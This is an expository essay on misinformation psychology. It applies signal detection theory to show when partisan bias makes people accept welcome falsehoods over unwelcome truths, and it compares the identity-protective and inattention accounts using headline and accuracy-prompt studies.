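# How a judge's prior beliefs and group identity change the persuasive advantage of truth

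## When a welcome falsehood beats an unwelcome truth

People judging whether claims are true usually accept more of the true ones than the false ones. The psychology article *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* describes them as quite good at telling the two apart. But people also more readily accept claims that suit their politics or existing opinions. Often both tendencies favor the same claim, because the true claim is also the welcome one. When the falsehood is welcome and the truth is not, the tendencies conflict, and sometimes the preference for welcome claims is strong enough that people accept the falsehood more often than the truth.

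A *judge* is anyone who decides whether a claim is true, or which of two arguments or answers is better. Examples include a voter reading a headline, a juror, and a person who compares two answers from an AI system to produce preference data, the records of such choices that developers use to train it. The *truth advantage* is how much more readily judges accept a claim, or side with someone arguing for it, when it is true than when it is false. A claim is *congruent* if it fits the judge's beliefs or group identity and *incongruent* if it clashes with them. For an American Democrat, a headline that flatters a Democratic senator is congruent whether or not it is accurate. A *reversal* occurs when judges accept congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths.

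### Having a prior and having a stake

A claim can be congruent because the judge already believed something like it or because the judge would like it to be true. A *prior* is what a judge believed about the question, and how strongly, before seeing the claim or argument. A *stake* is a reason other than accuracy for wanting one answer. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) gives the standard political example. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy, so being wrong does her no harm. But she can lose the goodwill of people she depends on if she takes a side they oppose, which gives her a stake in the answer.

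Committed partisans tend both to believe their side's claims and to want them to be true. This is largely why, as *Of preferences and priors* reports, researchers still dispute whether partisan judgments reflect motivated reasoning, which is reasoning driven by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Outside politics, it is easier to find people who believe a claim without wanting it to be true, or who want it to be true without believing it.

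Someone who is sure of a wrong answer to a trivia question has a strong prior but very little to lose by dropping it. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them an answer to learn. In the first experiment, with 29 Columbia University students, the more confident a student had been in an error, the better the student later recalled the correction. The correlation was 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. This result is partly about memory, because when the same students went on to give what they took to be the true answer, the correlation was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. But there was no sign that confidence made an error harder to correct.

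A mock lawsuit shows that having a stake in a case can skew people's judgment even when they have no prior view of it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired up business students and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same file, and the researchers rewarded guesses that came close. In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, when the true award was $30,560. Because the roles were random, this difference must come from the role, and it appeared despite the reward for accuracy.

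### Signal detection theory

Comparing how strongly truth and congruence influence a judge requires a common scale. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, provides one.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle to work or drive. Some dry days start out grey and some wet days start out bright, so no rule avoids every mistake. How well she does depends partly on how different the mornings of wet and dry days look to her, and partly on how threatening the sky must look before she takes the car. If she starts driving under less threatening skies, she gets wet less often and drives needlessly more often, but she is no better at telling which days will be wet.

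Judging claims has the same structure. Each claim seems more or less plausible to the judge, who accepts it if it seems plausible enough. True claims tend to seem more plausible than false ones, though the two overlap a good deal. Accepting a true claim is a *hit*, and rejecting one is a *miss*. Accepting a false claim is a *false alarm*, and rejecting one is a *correct rejection*. Because the judge rejects every claim he or she doesn't accept, the hit rate H (the share of true claims accepted) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of false claims accepted) completely describe the judge's record.

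Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, turn these rates into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes +1, and about 16% becomes −1. The conversion matters because percentages understate distance near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% is a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations, while going from 89% to 99% is a shift of 1.1.

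*Truth sensitivity*, d′, is how far apart true and false claims lie, on average, in the judge's sense of what is plausible. A judge who accepts true and false claims at the same rate has a d′ of 0. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) gives the example of a judge who accepts 99% of true stories and 1% of false ones, which is a d′ of 4.65. The *acceptance threshold*, c, is how true a claim must seem before the judge calls it true. Zero is the neutral point, halfway between the two kinds of claim. A negative c means the judge tends to accept claims, and a positive c means the judge tends to reject them. A judge who accepts 99% of all claims, true and false alike, has a c of −2.33 and a d′ of 0.

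The usual version of the theory assumes that plausibility varies as much among true claims as among false ones. Scores of 0% or 100% also need a small adjustment, because their z-values are infinite.

A researcher can calculate d′ and c separately for congruent and incongruent claims. The *congruence bias* is the threshold for incongruent claims minus the threshold for congruent ones. Gawronski and colleagues call it partisan bias, and Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) call it myside bias in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* In their first experiment, Gawronski and colleagues showed Democrats and Republicans 60 headlines, with 15 true and 15 false ones favouring each party. They found a clearly lower threshold for congruent headlines but no detectable difference in d′. However, when Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies of real and fake news, people were better at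 telling true from false among headlines that suited their politics. A general condition for reversal therefore has to allow d′ to differ between congruent and incongruent claims.

### The reversal condition

Adding and subtracting the two definitions recovers the rates from the measures:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(FA) = −d′/2 − c

A reversal means that the false-alarm rate for congruent claims is higher than the hit rate for incongruent claims. Since z always rises with the proportion, this is the same as requiring z(FA) for congruent claims to be higher than z(H) for incongruent ones. Substituting from the lines above gives:

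−d′(congruent)/2 − c(congruent) > d′(incongruent)/2 − c(incongruent)

Moving the thresholds to the left and the sensitivities to the right:

c(incongruent) − c(congruent) > [d′(congruent) + d′(incongruent)] / 2

The left side is the congruence bias, and the right side is the average of the two truth sensitivities. A judge therefore accepts congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths exactly when congruence bias exceeds average truth sensitivity. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any judge's acceptance rates, whether or not plausibility follows a bell curve. It is only approximate when applied to averages of d′ and c across many people, because averaging people's z-scores generally gives a different result from averaging their acceptance rates and then taking the z-score.

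Here is an invented judge:

| Claims | True claims the judge accepts | False claims the judge accepts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| Incongruent | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | +0.48 |

For the congruent claims, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(55%) is 0.13, which gives a d′ of about 0.72 and a threshold of about −0.48. The incongruent claims have the same d′ and a threshold of about +0.48. Congruence bias is the distance between the two thresholds, about 0.97. This is larger than d′, so there is a reversal. In the table, the judge accepts 55% of the congruent falsehoods and only 45% of the incongruent truths.

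Yet the judge accepts 25 percentage points more of the true claims than of the false ones in both the congruent and the incongruent set. d′ is also the same in both, so the judge's politics have not made the judge worse at telling true claims from false ones within either set. The truth advantage can reverse only when congruent falsehoods are compared with incongruent truths, because the judge holds incongruent claims to a much stricter standard.

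This bias would barely lower the judge's overall accuracy. If half the claims in each set are true, the judge gets 62.5% of answers right, compared with 64% for a judge with the same d′ and a neutral threshold for every claim. The bias mainly changes the kind of mistake the judge makes. With congruent claims the judge mostly errs by believing falsehoods, and with incongruent claims mostly by rejecting truths.

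"Biased" and "unable to tell truth from falsehood" are therefore different findings, and a judge can be either without the other. Someone who accepts half of all claims, regardless of truth or congruence, has no congruence bias and no truth sensitivity. Now suppose the invented judge's d′ rose to 1.5 while the bias stayed at 0.97. The judge would accept about 40% of congruent falsehoods and 60% of incongruent truths, so the reversal would disappear even though the double standard was as large as before. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, calls for remedies that match the cause. A course in spotting fabricated stories may do little for someone whose main problem is a double standard.

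### What can move a threshold

Congruence bias is a measurement, and it leaves open why the two thresholds differ. Either a prior or a stake could be responsible. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, set out the threshold that serves a judge best, given what the judge expects and what the judge wants:

best c = [ln(prior odds that the claim is false) + ln(payoff ratio)] / d′

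Here ln is the natural logarithm. The payoff ratio is what the judge gains by being right rather than wrong about a false claim, divided by the corresponding gain for a true claim. If the two gains are equal, the second term is zero and only the prior matters.

The claims that the invented judge accepts cannot show whether its thresholds come from expectations or preferences. If the judge cares only about accuracy and expects 59% of congruent claims and 41% of incongruent ones to be true, the formula gives thresholds of −0.48 and +0.48, the same as in the table. The thresholds and every acceptance rate are also the same if the judge has no expectations either way but puts about 1.4 times as much weight on being right about congruent truths as about congruent falsehoods, with the opposite preference for incongruent claims.

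There is experimental evidence that a prior can do this without a stake. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* describes experiments in which researchers told participants how likely a barely perceptible touch was. When it was likely, participants lowered their threshold for reporting one by about 0.21, though they had no obvious stake in feeling it. Similarly, Hubeny and colleagues note that people in everyday life have a fairly low threshold overall for accepting information as true, because most of the information they come across is true.

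When truth sensitivity is low, even a modest prior can produce a reversal. Suppose a judge wants only to be accurate and expects congruent claims to be true as often as incongruent claims are false. With a d′ of 0.72, the formula predicts a reversal if the judge expects more than about 56% of congruent claims to be true. With a d′ of 2, the threshold is about 88%. A reversal is therefore not in itself evidence of motivated reasoning, though the formula does not show whether real judges' priors are well founded.

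Batailler and colleagues raise a further ambiguity when discussing headlines that people have seen before. A lower c may mean that the judge demands less of a claim, or that the claim looks truer while the judge's standard stays the same. Lowering the standard produces the same answers as making every claim look truer by the same amount.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why people accept welcome falsehoods. The identity view is that people have a stake in beliefs that support their group, so they accept claims that flatter it and reject claims that embarrass it, whether or not the claims are true. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand favor the inattention view, which is that people believe falsehoods because they do not stop to think. This would lower d′ for congruent and incongruent claims alike. The third view is that judges use their priors reasonably,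 trying to be accurate but differing over which evidence is credible. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* finds that the evidence fits this view as well as it fits the identity view.

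## The view that identity decides what people accept

The identity view grew out of a dispute over whether wishes affect beliefs. By the 1970s psychologists had collected many apparent cases of wishful thinking, but critics could explain each of them without mentioning wishes. For example, someone may attribute her success to talent because that fits what she already believed about herself. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) answered the critics by proposing a mechanism. People who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The wish influences which memories they search for and which standards they apply, but they don't notice this, so the case looks objective to them.

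Kunda and colleagues found some of the evidence for a biased memory search. They led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted each person was. People who had learned to value introversion produced more introverted memories, and produced them sooner. People can also adjust their standards to suit themselves. Most rate themselves above average on vague traits such as sensitivity, which each person can define favorably. This tendency weakened when researchers supplied a specific definition.

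In this theory, wishes have a limited effect on beliefs. The extraverts in those experiments still rated themselves as more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value. In a classic experiment from 1959, people who had just described a dull task as very enjoyable rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about −0.45 for people's initial attitudes. Their attitudes had shifted, but much less than their description of the task implied. If Kunda is right, a stake in the answer should distort judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous enough to support a case for either answer.

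Wanting to be accurate can reduce these distortions. For example, people who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions. But this expectation helps only if people have it before they see the evidence, which suggests that motives affect how people take in the evidence. Wanting to be accurate also helps only if people have a better way to reason. Kunda notes cases where people who tried harder to be accurate reasoned worse because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

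### Why loyalty can outweigh accuracy

Kunda's theory covers any wish about any conclusion, and Kahan explains why political wishes should be so strong. As in his climate example, being wrong harms a voter far less than disagreeing with her friends does. But she has every reason to be right about whether her car's brakes work. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, argues that people therefore credit or dismiss evidence according to the beliefs that prevail in their group. He calls this *identity-protective cognition*. It makes people quicker to accept misinformation that affirms their identity, and slower to give it up when corrected.

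On this account, the bias need not be a failure of intelligence. Kahan reports that on issues tied to group identity, the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarized. *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* describes this thinking as serving people's interest in holding beliefs that show loyalty to their group. Each person may gain from it even if the group ends up with bad policy. Kahan concludes that correct information is not enough, and that communicators also need to keep factual questions from becoming signs of group membership.

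In 2018 the psychologists Van Bavel and Pereira, in *The Partisan Brain*, put the competition between accuracy and loyalty into a formula:

V = w₁ × Accuracy − (w₂ × Belonging + w₃ × Epistemic + w₄ × Existential + w₅ × Status + w₆ × System + w₇ × Moral + …)

V is how much a person values having accurate beliefs, and each w is the weight they put on a goal. "Epistemic" is a desire for certainty and order, and "System" is a desire to defend existing social arrangements. When the goals in brackets outweigh accuracy, people adopt their party's beliefs, so they are right only when the party is right. Scientists, investigative journalists and jurors often belong to groups that prize accuracy, so for them the identity goals can add to the accuracy goal instead of subtracting from it.

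The formula has no units and no method for measuring the weights. It predicts that more weight on belonging will make a partisan less accurate when the party is wrong, but it does not specify how much weight would produce a reversal.

The argument from social penalties also has a gap. Friends can punish only the opinions they hear, so a partisan could privately believe the truth and publicly repeat the party line. Van Bavel and Pereira acknowledge this possibility in discussing a survey about two photographs of presidential inaugurations. Donald Trump's supporters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's supporters or non-voters to mistake the crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration for the crowd at Trump's in 2017. Some may have convinced themselves of the wrong answer, but others may have known the right one and refused to concede it, so a reversal in people's answers doesn't always mean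 that their beliefs have reversed.

### How a stake could change a judgment

A stake could first affect which claims a judge examines closely. If partisans accept welcome claims without checking them and check unwelcome ones fairly, their truth sensitivity should be higher for unwelcome claims. The headline studies described earlier found no sign of this. So if partisans do examine unwelcome headlines more closely, they are probably looking for reasons to reject them.

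Van Bavel and Pereira also report that people trust politicians from the other party less and more readily notice them dodging a question. *Updating the identity-based model of belief* (Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cover whether partisans look for further evidence, where they look and which sources they trust. A judge who believes only their own side's outlets will accept those outlets' falsehoods and miss truths reported elsewhere. But a judge with good reason to think the other side's outlets unreliable would do the same, so distrust alone does not reveal a motive.

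A stake in the answer could also determine when people stop looking for evidence. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this stopping point "freezing", and in his account people with different goals reason in much the same way but freeze at different points. Suppose a judge can look at up to three independent pieces of evidence about a claim, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. The judge stops at the first piece that supports the answer he or she wants, and accepts the unwanted answer only if all three pieces point to it.

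| Claims | Accepted if each piece is right 60% of the time | Accepted if each piece is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent truths | 94% | 99.9% |
| Congruent falsehoods | 78% | 27% |
| Incongruent truths | 22% | 73% |
| Incongruent falsehoods | 6% | 0.1% |

With the weaker evidence, the reversal is very large, although the judge never misreads a piece. The judge's d′ is 0.74 for both kinds of claim. Always looking at all three pieces and going with the majority would give a d′ of 0.76, which is only slightly better. Almost all the loss of accuracy comes from the gap between the judge's thresholds for the two kinds of claim, which is 2.3 standard deviations.

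The stronger evidence removes the reversal, even though the judge uses the same stopping rule. If each piece is right with probability p, the judge accepts a congruent falsehood with probability 1 − p³ and an incongruent truth with probability p³. The falsehood is more likely to be accepted only when p is below about 79%. This illustrates Kunda's limit, since good evidence makes it harder to build a case for the wrong answer. Her theory goes further than freezing, because she thinks goals can also change which facts and rules come to mind.

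### Evidence from partisans

Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, tested the identity account against two rivals. In the first, people believe news that bolsters their values. In the second, which they call the confirmation bias hypothesis, people believe news that fits their stereotypes of political groups. In three experiments, 1,420 Americans read news about what members of their own party or the other party had done. As the identity account predicts, both Democrats and Republicans more readily believed that their own side had upheld values and that the other side had undermined them.

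The result is clearer evidence against the first rival explanation than against the second. Loving one's values doesn't obviously make it easier to believe that opponents have betrayed those values. But a Democrat who thinks well of Democrats also expects them to behave well, so she both welcomes flattering news about them and finds it likely to be true. Identity also can't explain why Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe fake news that had nothing to do with politics.

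A further weakness of the American evidence is that party and values are so closely linked that it is hard to tell which matters. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, studied Germany, where people with similar values often support different parties. They asked 1,359 people to judge 20 claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct answer suited the left for ten claims and the right for the other ten. For example, the claim that German greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year is false, and rejecting it suits the right. Each person's bias score was the difference in accuracy between the two sets. The researchers concluded that the bias reflected both party identity and political values.

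Stolp and colleagues also concluded that the bias is distinct from a lack of knowledge, as the identity view requires. In their first study, of 446 people, the correlation between the bias score and political knowledge was only −0.14. But the score runs from left-leaning to right-leaning, so the correlation mostly reflects the direction of people's bias and reveals little about its strength. The researchers also kept mainly claims on which political orientation predicted who answered correctly, so the test is useful for comparing people but can't show how common the bias is across political claims in general.

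If values count as well as parties, "identity" has to mean more than group membership. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) suggests that the more central an attitude is to someone's sense of self, the more strongly the person will defend it. Even a coffee drinker who resists bad news about coffee might be defending a small part of who she is. A definition this broad risks leaving nothing that could count against the theory. Hutmacher and colleagues themselves point to signs of motivated reasoning in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on the self.

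*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) provides the broadest evidence that partisans apply a double standard. It combined 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total, that varied whether nearly identical information suited a participant's politics. In one, Democrats and Republicans read the same welfare policy, but some were told that congressional Democrats supported it and others that congressional Republicans did. In another, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated studies that differed only in their results.

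On average, participants rated the congenial version more highly, with a correlation of 0.245 between congeniality and rating. If half the participants see each version, this corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. Correlations in individual experiments ranged from almost zero to 0.696, and 39 of the 51 experiments showed a statistically significant bias. The nine unpublished experiments averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones, so the overall figure may be somewhat too high.

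In these experiments, people mostly rated policies, conduct or research methods. The experiments did not compare true claims with false ones, so they support the idea of a double standard but do not show that it is strong enough to reverse truth's persuasive advantage.

The psychologists Baron and Jost raised a more basic objection, to which *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) is a reply. They argued that the experiments measured rational belief updating, not bias. Someone with good grounds to think the death penalty deters murder may reasonably suspect a flaw in a study that finds the opposite, just as anyone would suspect a bathroom scale that showed a ten-kilogram loss overnight. Two people with different priors could therefore rate the same study differently without either wanting a particular answer.

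Ditto and colleagues had tried to guard against this by leaving out experiments that measured only general attitudes, because someone who starts out opposed to the death penalty may still oppose it after responding properly to new evidence. They argued that a study's quality, by contrast, does not depend on what the reader already thought. The bathroom scale example suggests otherwise, since a surprising result can itself be evidence of a bad method. They also conceded that party labels can be useful cues, since a voter who usually agrees with a party has some reason to expect to like its next policy. The bias was about as large when researchers varied the content (0.236) as when they varied the source (0.251), so labels do not fully explain it, but priors can affect judgments of content too.

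Ditto and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a catch-22. To give people different motives, an experimenter has to give them different information, and that information, rather than the motive, might change their judgments. Comparing existing groups does not solve the problem because, as *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* points out, Democrats and Republicans already differ in what they know.

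### What the identity view predicts

According to the identity view, two judges with the same knowledge and expectations but different loyalties should have different thresholds for accepting the same claim. If only priors mattered, their thresholds would be the same. Researchers can test this by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups do not differ in what they knew beforehand.

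The identity view also predicts that the truth advantage will shrink as stakes rise, at least when the truth is unwelcome. As loyalty becomes more important, the thresholds for accepting congruent and incongruent claims should move further apart, until the advantage reverses. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* offers tentative support. It links moralized and extreme attitudes to more one-sided sharing of news, though people can share a story without believing it.

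Conversely, giving people more reason to be accurate should reduce the bias. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports that it did, although people improved only at recognizing true headlines, not false ones. *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans' belief in false news* (2023) tested a gentler approach, a message that presented accuracy as a conservative value. The message increased how much participants said they valued accurate beliefs, but it did not make Republicans less likely to believe false news. A defender of the identity view could reply that people risk nothing by saying they value accuracy, and that the message did not change the consequences of disagreeing with their party.

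## The view that people believe falsehoods because they do not stop to think

Pennycook and Rand think a partisan who accepts a flattering falsehood has usually been careless. They argue that most people want to be right about the news and could recognize many fabricated headlines if they gave them some thought. On the identity view, by contrast, the partisan has something to gain from accepting the falsehood.

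The word "inattention" covers two different failures. Someone may consider whether a headline is true but go with a first impression that is wrong, in which case they need to think harder. Or someone may not think about accuracy at all, and share a headline on social media because it is funny or embarrasses the other party. That person might have correctly said the headline was false if a friend had asked, so a reminder to consider accuracy may be all they need.

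### Intuition and poor judgment

The best-known evidence about judgment comes from Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*. They ran two studies in 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 802 people saw 30 headlines laid out like Facebook posts and rated each on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Half were true stories from mainstream outlets, and half were fabrications from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each half contained five headlines that suited Democrats, five that suited Republicans and five with no political content. The fabrications included claims that a Pennsylvania court had authorized Trump's removal and that Clinton had been drunk and violent on election night. In the second study, 2,644 people rated 24 political headlines, again half true and half false.

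Participants also took the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. Since the arithmetic is easy, Pennycook and Rand treat the score mainly as a measure of whether people check their first thought. They concede that the score partly reflects skill with numbers, although four of their seven problems were not numerical.

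Kahan's theory and this view make opposite predictions about congruent falsehoods. If reflective partisans use their skill to defend their group, high scorers should find these falsehoods more believable than low scorers do. If reflection mostly corrects bad first impressions, high scorers should find them less believable. They should also show better discernment, which is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whichever party the headlines suit. The table shows how test scores correlated with discernment and with people's ratings of congruent falsehoods.

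| Participants | Rated accuracy of congruent falsehoods | Discernment, congruent headlines | Discernment, incongruent headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, study 1 | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Trump supporters, study 1 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Clinton supporters, study 2 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Trump supporters, study 2 | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the correlations except the −0.08 are large enough to distinguish from zero, and they support Pennycook and Rand. Hubeny and colleagues note that studies in many other countries have also linked reflection to discernment. But the link is modest. Even at the strongest correlation, 0.28, test scores account for only about 8% of the variation in discernment.

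Two other findings led Pennycook and Rand to doubt motivated reasoning more generally. First, people had better discernment for congruent headlines than for incongruent ones, by 0.32 standard deviations in the first study and 0.18 in the second. If loyalty kept people from noticing flaws in stories that flattered their side, their discernment should have been worse for congruent headlines. Second, high scorers were more skeptical than low scorers of implausible headlines and more accepting of plausible ones. Across 44 political headlines, the correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of reflection was about 0.8 for both Clinton and Trump supporters, and it made little difference which party the headline favored.

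Reflective people may also know more, so these correlations cannot show that thinking itself helps. To test this, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, varied how much people could think. Participants first had seven seconds to judge each headline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then judged it again with no time limit. On the second attempt they believed fewer false headlines, congruent or not, and about as many true ones. The extra thought did not change how much they favored congruent headlines.

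Other experiments also found that people are worse at telling true news from false under time pressure. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, a six-second deadline lowered truth sensitivity but did not change the acceptance threshold. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested this in daily life by sending news to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. An AI model had inserted falsehoods into some of the stories. When people had only seven seconds to read a story, the gap between their ratings of true and false news shrank by about a quarter, even though they had unlimited time to rate it afterwards.

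Together, these results are strong evidence that thinking makes people better judges of news headlines, not more partisan ones. They are weaker evidence against the identity view as a whole, because loyalty could shape a first impression that further thought does not fully correct. Participants in the 2019 studies did tend to rate falsehoods as more accurate when they suited their own side. Pennycook and Rand suggest that the two sides had different priors about what was plausible, but they did not measure those priors. Two later reanalyses argued that they had underestimated the influence of partisanship, according to *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*

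### Overall belief and discernment

Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, distinguish *overall belief*, the average of a person's belief in true and false news, from *discernment*, belief in true news minus belief in false news. People can therefore have higher overall belief in news that favors their own side without being less discerning about it. Discernment corresponds roughly to truth sensitivity, and higher overall belief to a lower acceptance threshold.

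In data from 14 studies, how much people believed headlines overall depended much more on whether the headlines matched their politics than on how reflective they were. More reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. People were also better at this when the headlines matched their politics, but that difference was only about half as large. Pennycook and Rand conclude that political motives are not the main reason people fail to tell true news from false.

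This conclusion is about discernment, so a large enough congruence bias could still make people believe congruent falsehoods more than incongruent truths. Pennycook and Rand say that, for news, "politics does not trump truth", because people typically believe true but incongruent news much more than false but congruent news.

### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

That claim is about what people believe, which can differ greatly from what they share. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 36 political headlines to about 1,000 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter and were willing to share political content. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each set was split evenly between headlines that favored Democrats and headlines that favored Republicans. They randomly assigned people either to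 judge each headline's accuracy or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

| Question | True minus false | Congruent minus incongruent | Incongruent truths minus congruent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 55.9 points | 10.1 points | about 46 points |
| Would you consider sharing it? | 5.9 points | 19.3 points | about −13 points |

The figures are differences in the percentage of headlines to which people answered yes. The last column is the gap between incongruent truths and congruent falsehoods, which, with equal numbers of each kind of headline, equals the effect of truth minus the effect of congruence. The negative figure means that people were more willing to share congruent falsehoods than incongruent truths, but there was nothing close to such a reversal in judgments of accuracy. For example, only 15.7% of Republicans believed a headline about the arrest of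 over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

Pennycook and colleagues consider three explanations for why people share falsehoods. People may be confused about what is true, they may put helping their party ahead of truth, or they may not be thinking about accuracy. Confusion cannot fully explain the sharing, since people were willing to share twice as many politically congruent falsehoods as they believed. The preference explanation fits poorly with what participants said. When asked how important it was to share only accurate news, they most often answered "extremely important".

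People who say they care about accuracy could be saying so to look good, but the inattention explanation allows them to mean it. Pennycook and Rand's *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) describes a model in which people have several goals but weigh only those that come to mind. In Van Bavel and Pereira's formula, by contrast, people trade accuracy off against belonging and other goals. In Pennycook and Rand's model, a person could care twice as much about accuracy as about her party and still share a falsehood that flatters it, because social media had drawn her attention to the party and she did not consider accuracy.

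Reminding people about accuracy can distinguish between these explanations, because it should help if they have lost sight of accuracy but change nothing if they knowingly put their party ahead of the truth. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, participants said how likely they were to share each of 24 political headlines. Some first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help with another study. This lowered their willingness to share false headlines by between 5 and 6 points on a 100-point scale and had no detectable effect on true ones. The gap between true and false headlines was therefore 2.0 times as large with the reminder as without it in one experiment, and 2.4 times as large in the other.

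Several findings support the inattention explanation. The reminder had the most effect on the headlines that seemed least believable, and it worked better on congruent headlines than on incongruent ones. It did not change how important people said accuracy was, so it probably affected their attention rather than their values. In a further experiment with 1,268 people, rating how funny a headline was had no such effect.

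Pennycook and colleagues also estimated how much each explanation contributes. In an experiment with 710 people, some rated the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it. This cut the sharing of false headlines by 51% relative to a comparison group, a reduction the researchers attribute to inattention. They attribute another 33% of the comparison group's sharing of false headlines to confusion, because people believed the headlines they shared, and the remaining 16% to preference, because people shared headlines they had rated inaccurate.

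The estimate for inattention may be too high. Someone who has just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say she would share it, even if she knew all along that it was false. Identity could also cause some of the confusion, since a person may believe the headline out of loyalty. The experiment therefore suggests that few people knowingly share falsehoods, but it does not show why people believe them.

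The researchers then tried a reminder on Twitter. They sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy, and asked how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. On days when users would have tweeted, the average quality of the news sources they shared in the next 24 hours rose by 4.8%. The improvement came from retweets without comment, which presumably involve less thought than writing a post.

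Reminding people to think about accuracy has a small effect in absolute terms. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Without a reminder, average willingness to share on a 100-point scale was 34.1 for false headlines and 39.6 for true ones. With a reminder, it was 30.9 for false headlines and 40.4 for true ones. The gap grew from 5.5 points to 9.5, an increase of about 70% but only 4 points.

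Independent evidence is weaker. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* found that a reminder nearly tripled the gap for headlines about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated that experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* and found no effect in the first 701 people, then a small one after expanding the sample to 1,583. In *Good news or bad news?* (2025), a study of 40 high-school students, a reminder made them less willing to share both true and false headlines and did not improve their truth sensitivity.

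### What the inattention view predicts

If people judge badly because they rely on intuition, more thought should help both Democrats and Republicans tell true claims from false ones, whether the claims are politically congruent or incongruent. That could end a reversal even if the bias toward congruent claims stayed the same. But people think about a headline largely by comparing it with what they already know. Pennycook and Rand accept that reflection may not help where partisan media or political leaders have badly distorted that knowledge, as they think has happened with climate change.

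The inattention view also applies to the people who compare AI answers to produce preference data. A rater who simply picks the answer she prefers may, like someone deciding what to share, choose a congruent falsehood because it is pleasant to read, without considering whether it is true. If so, telling her to attend to accuracy should recover most of the truth advantage. The headline experiment gives some reason to expect this, since the gap between true and false headlines was 5.9 points when people considered sharing and 55.9 points when they judged accuracy.

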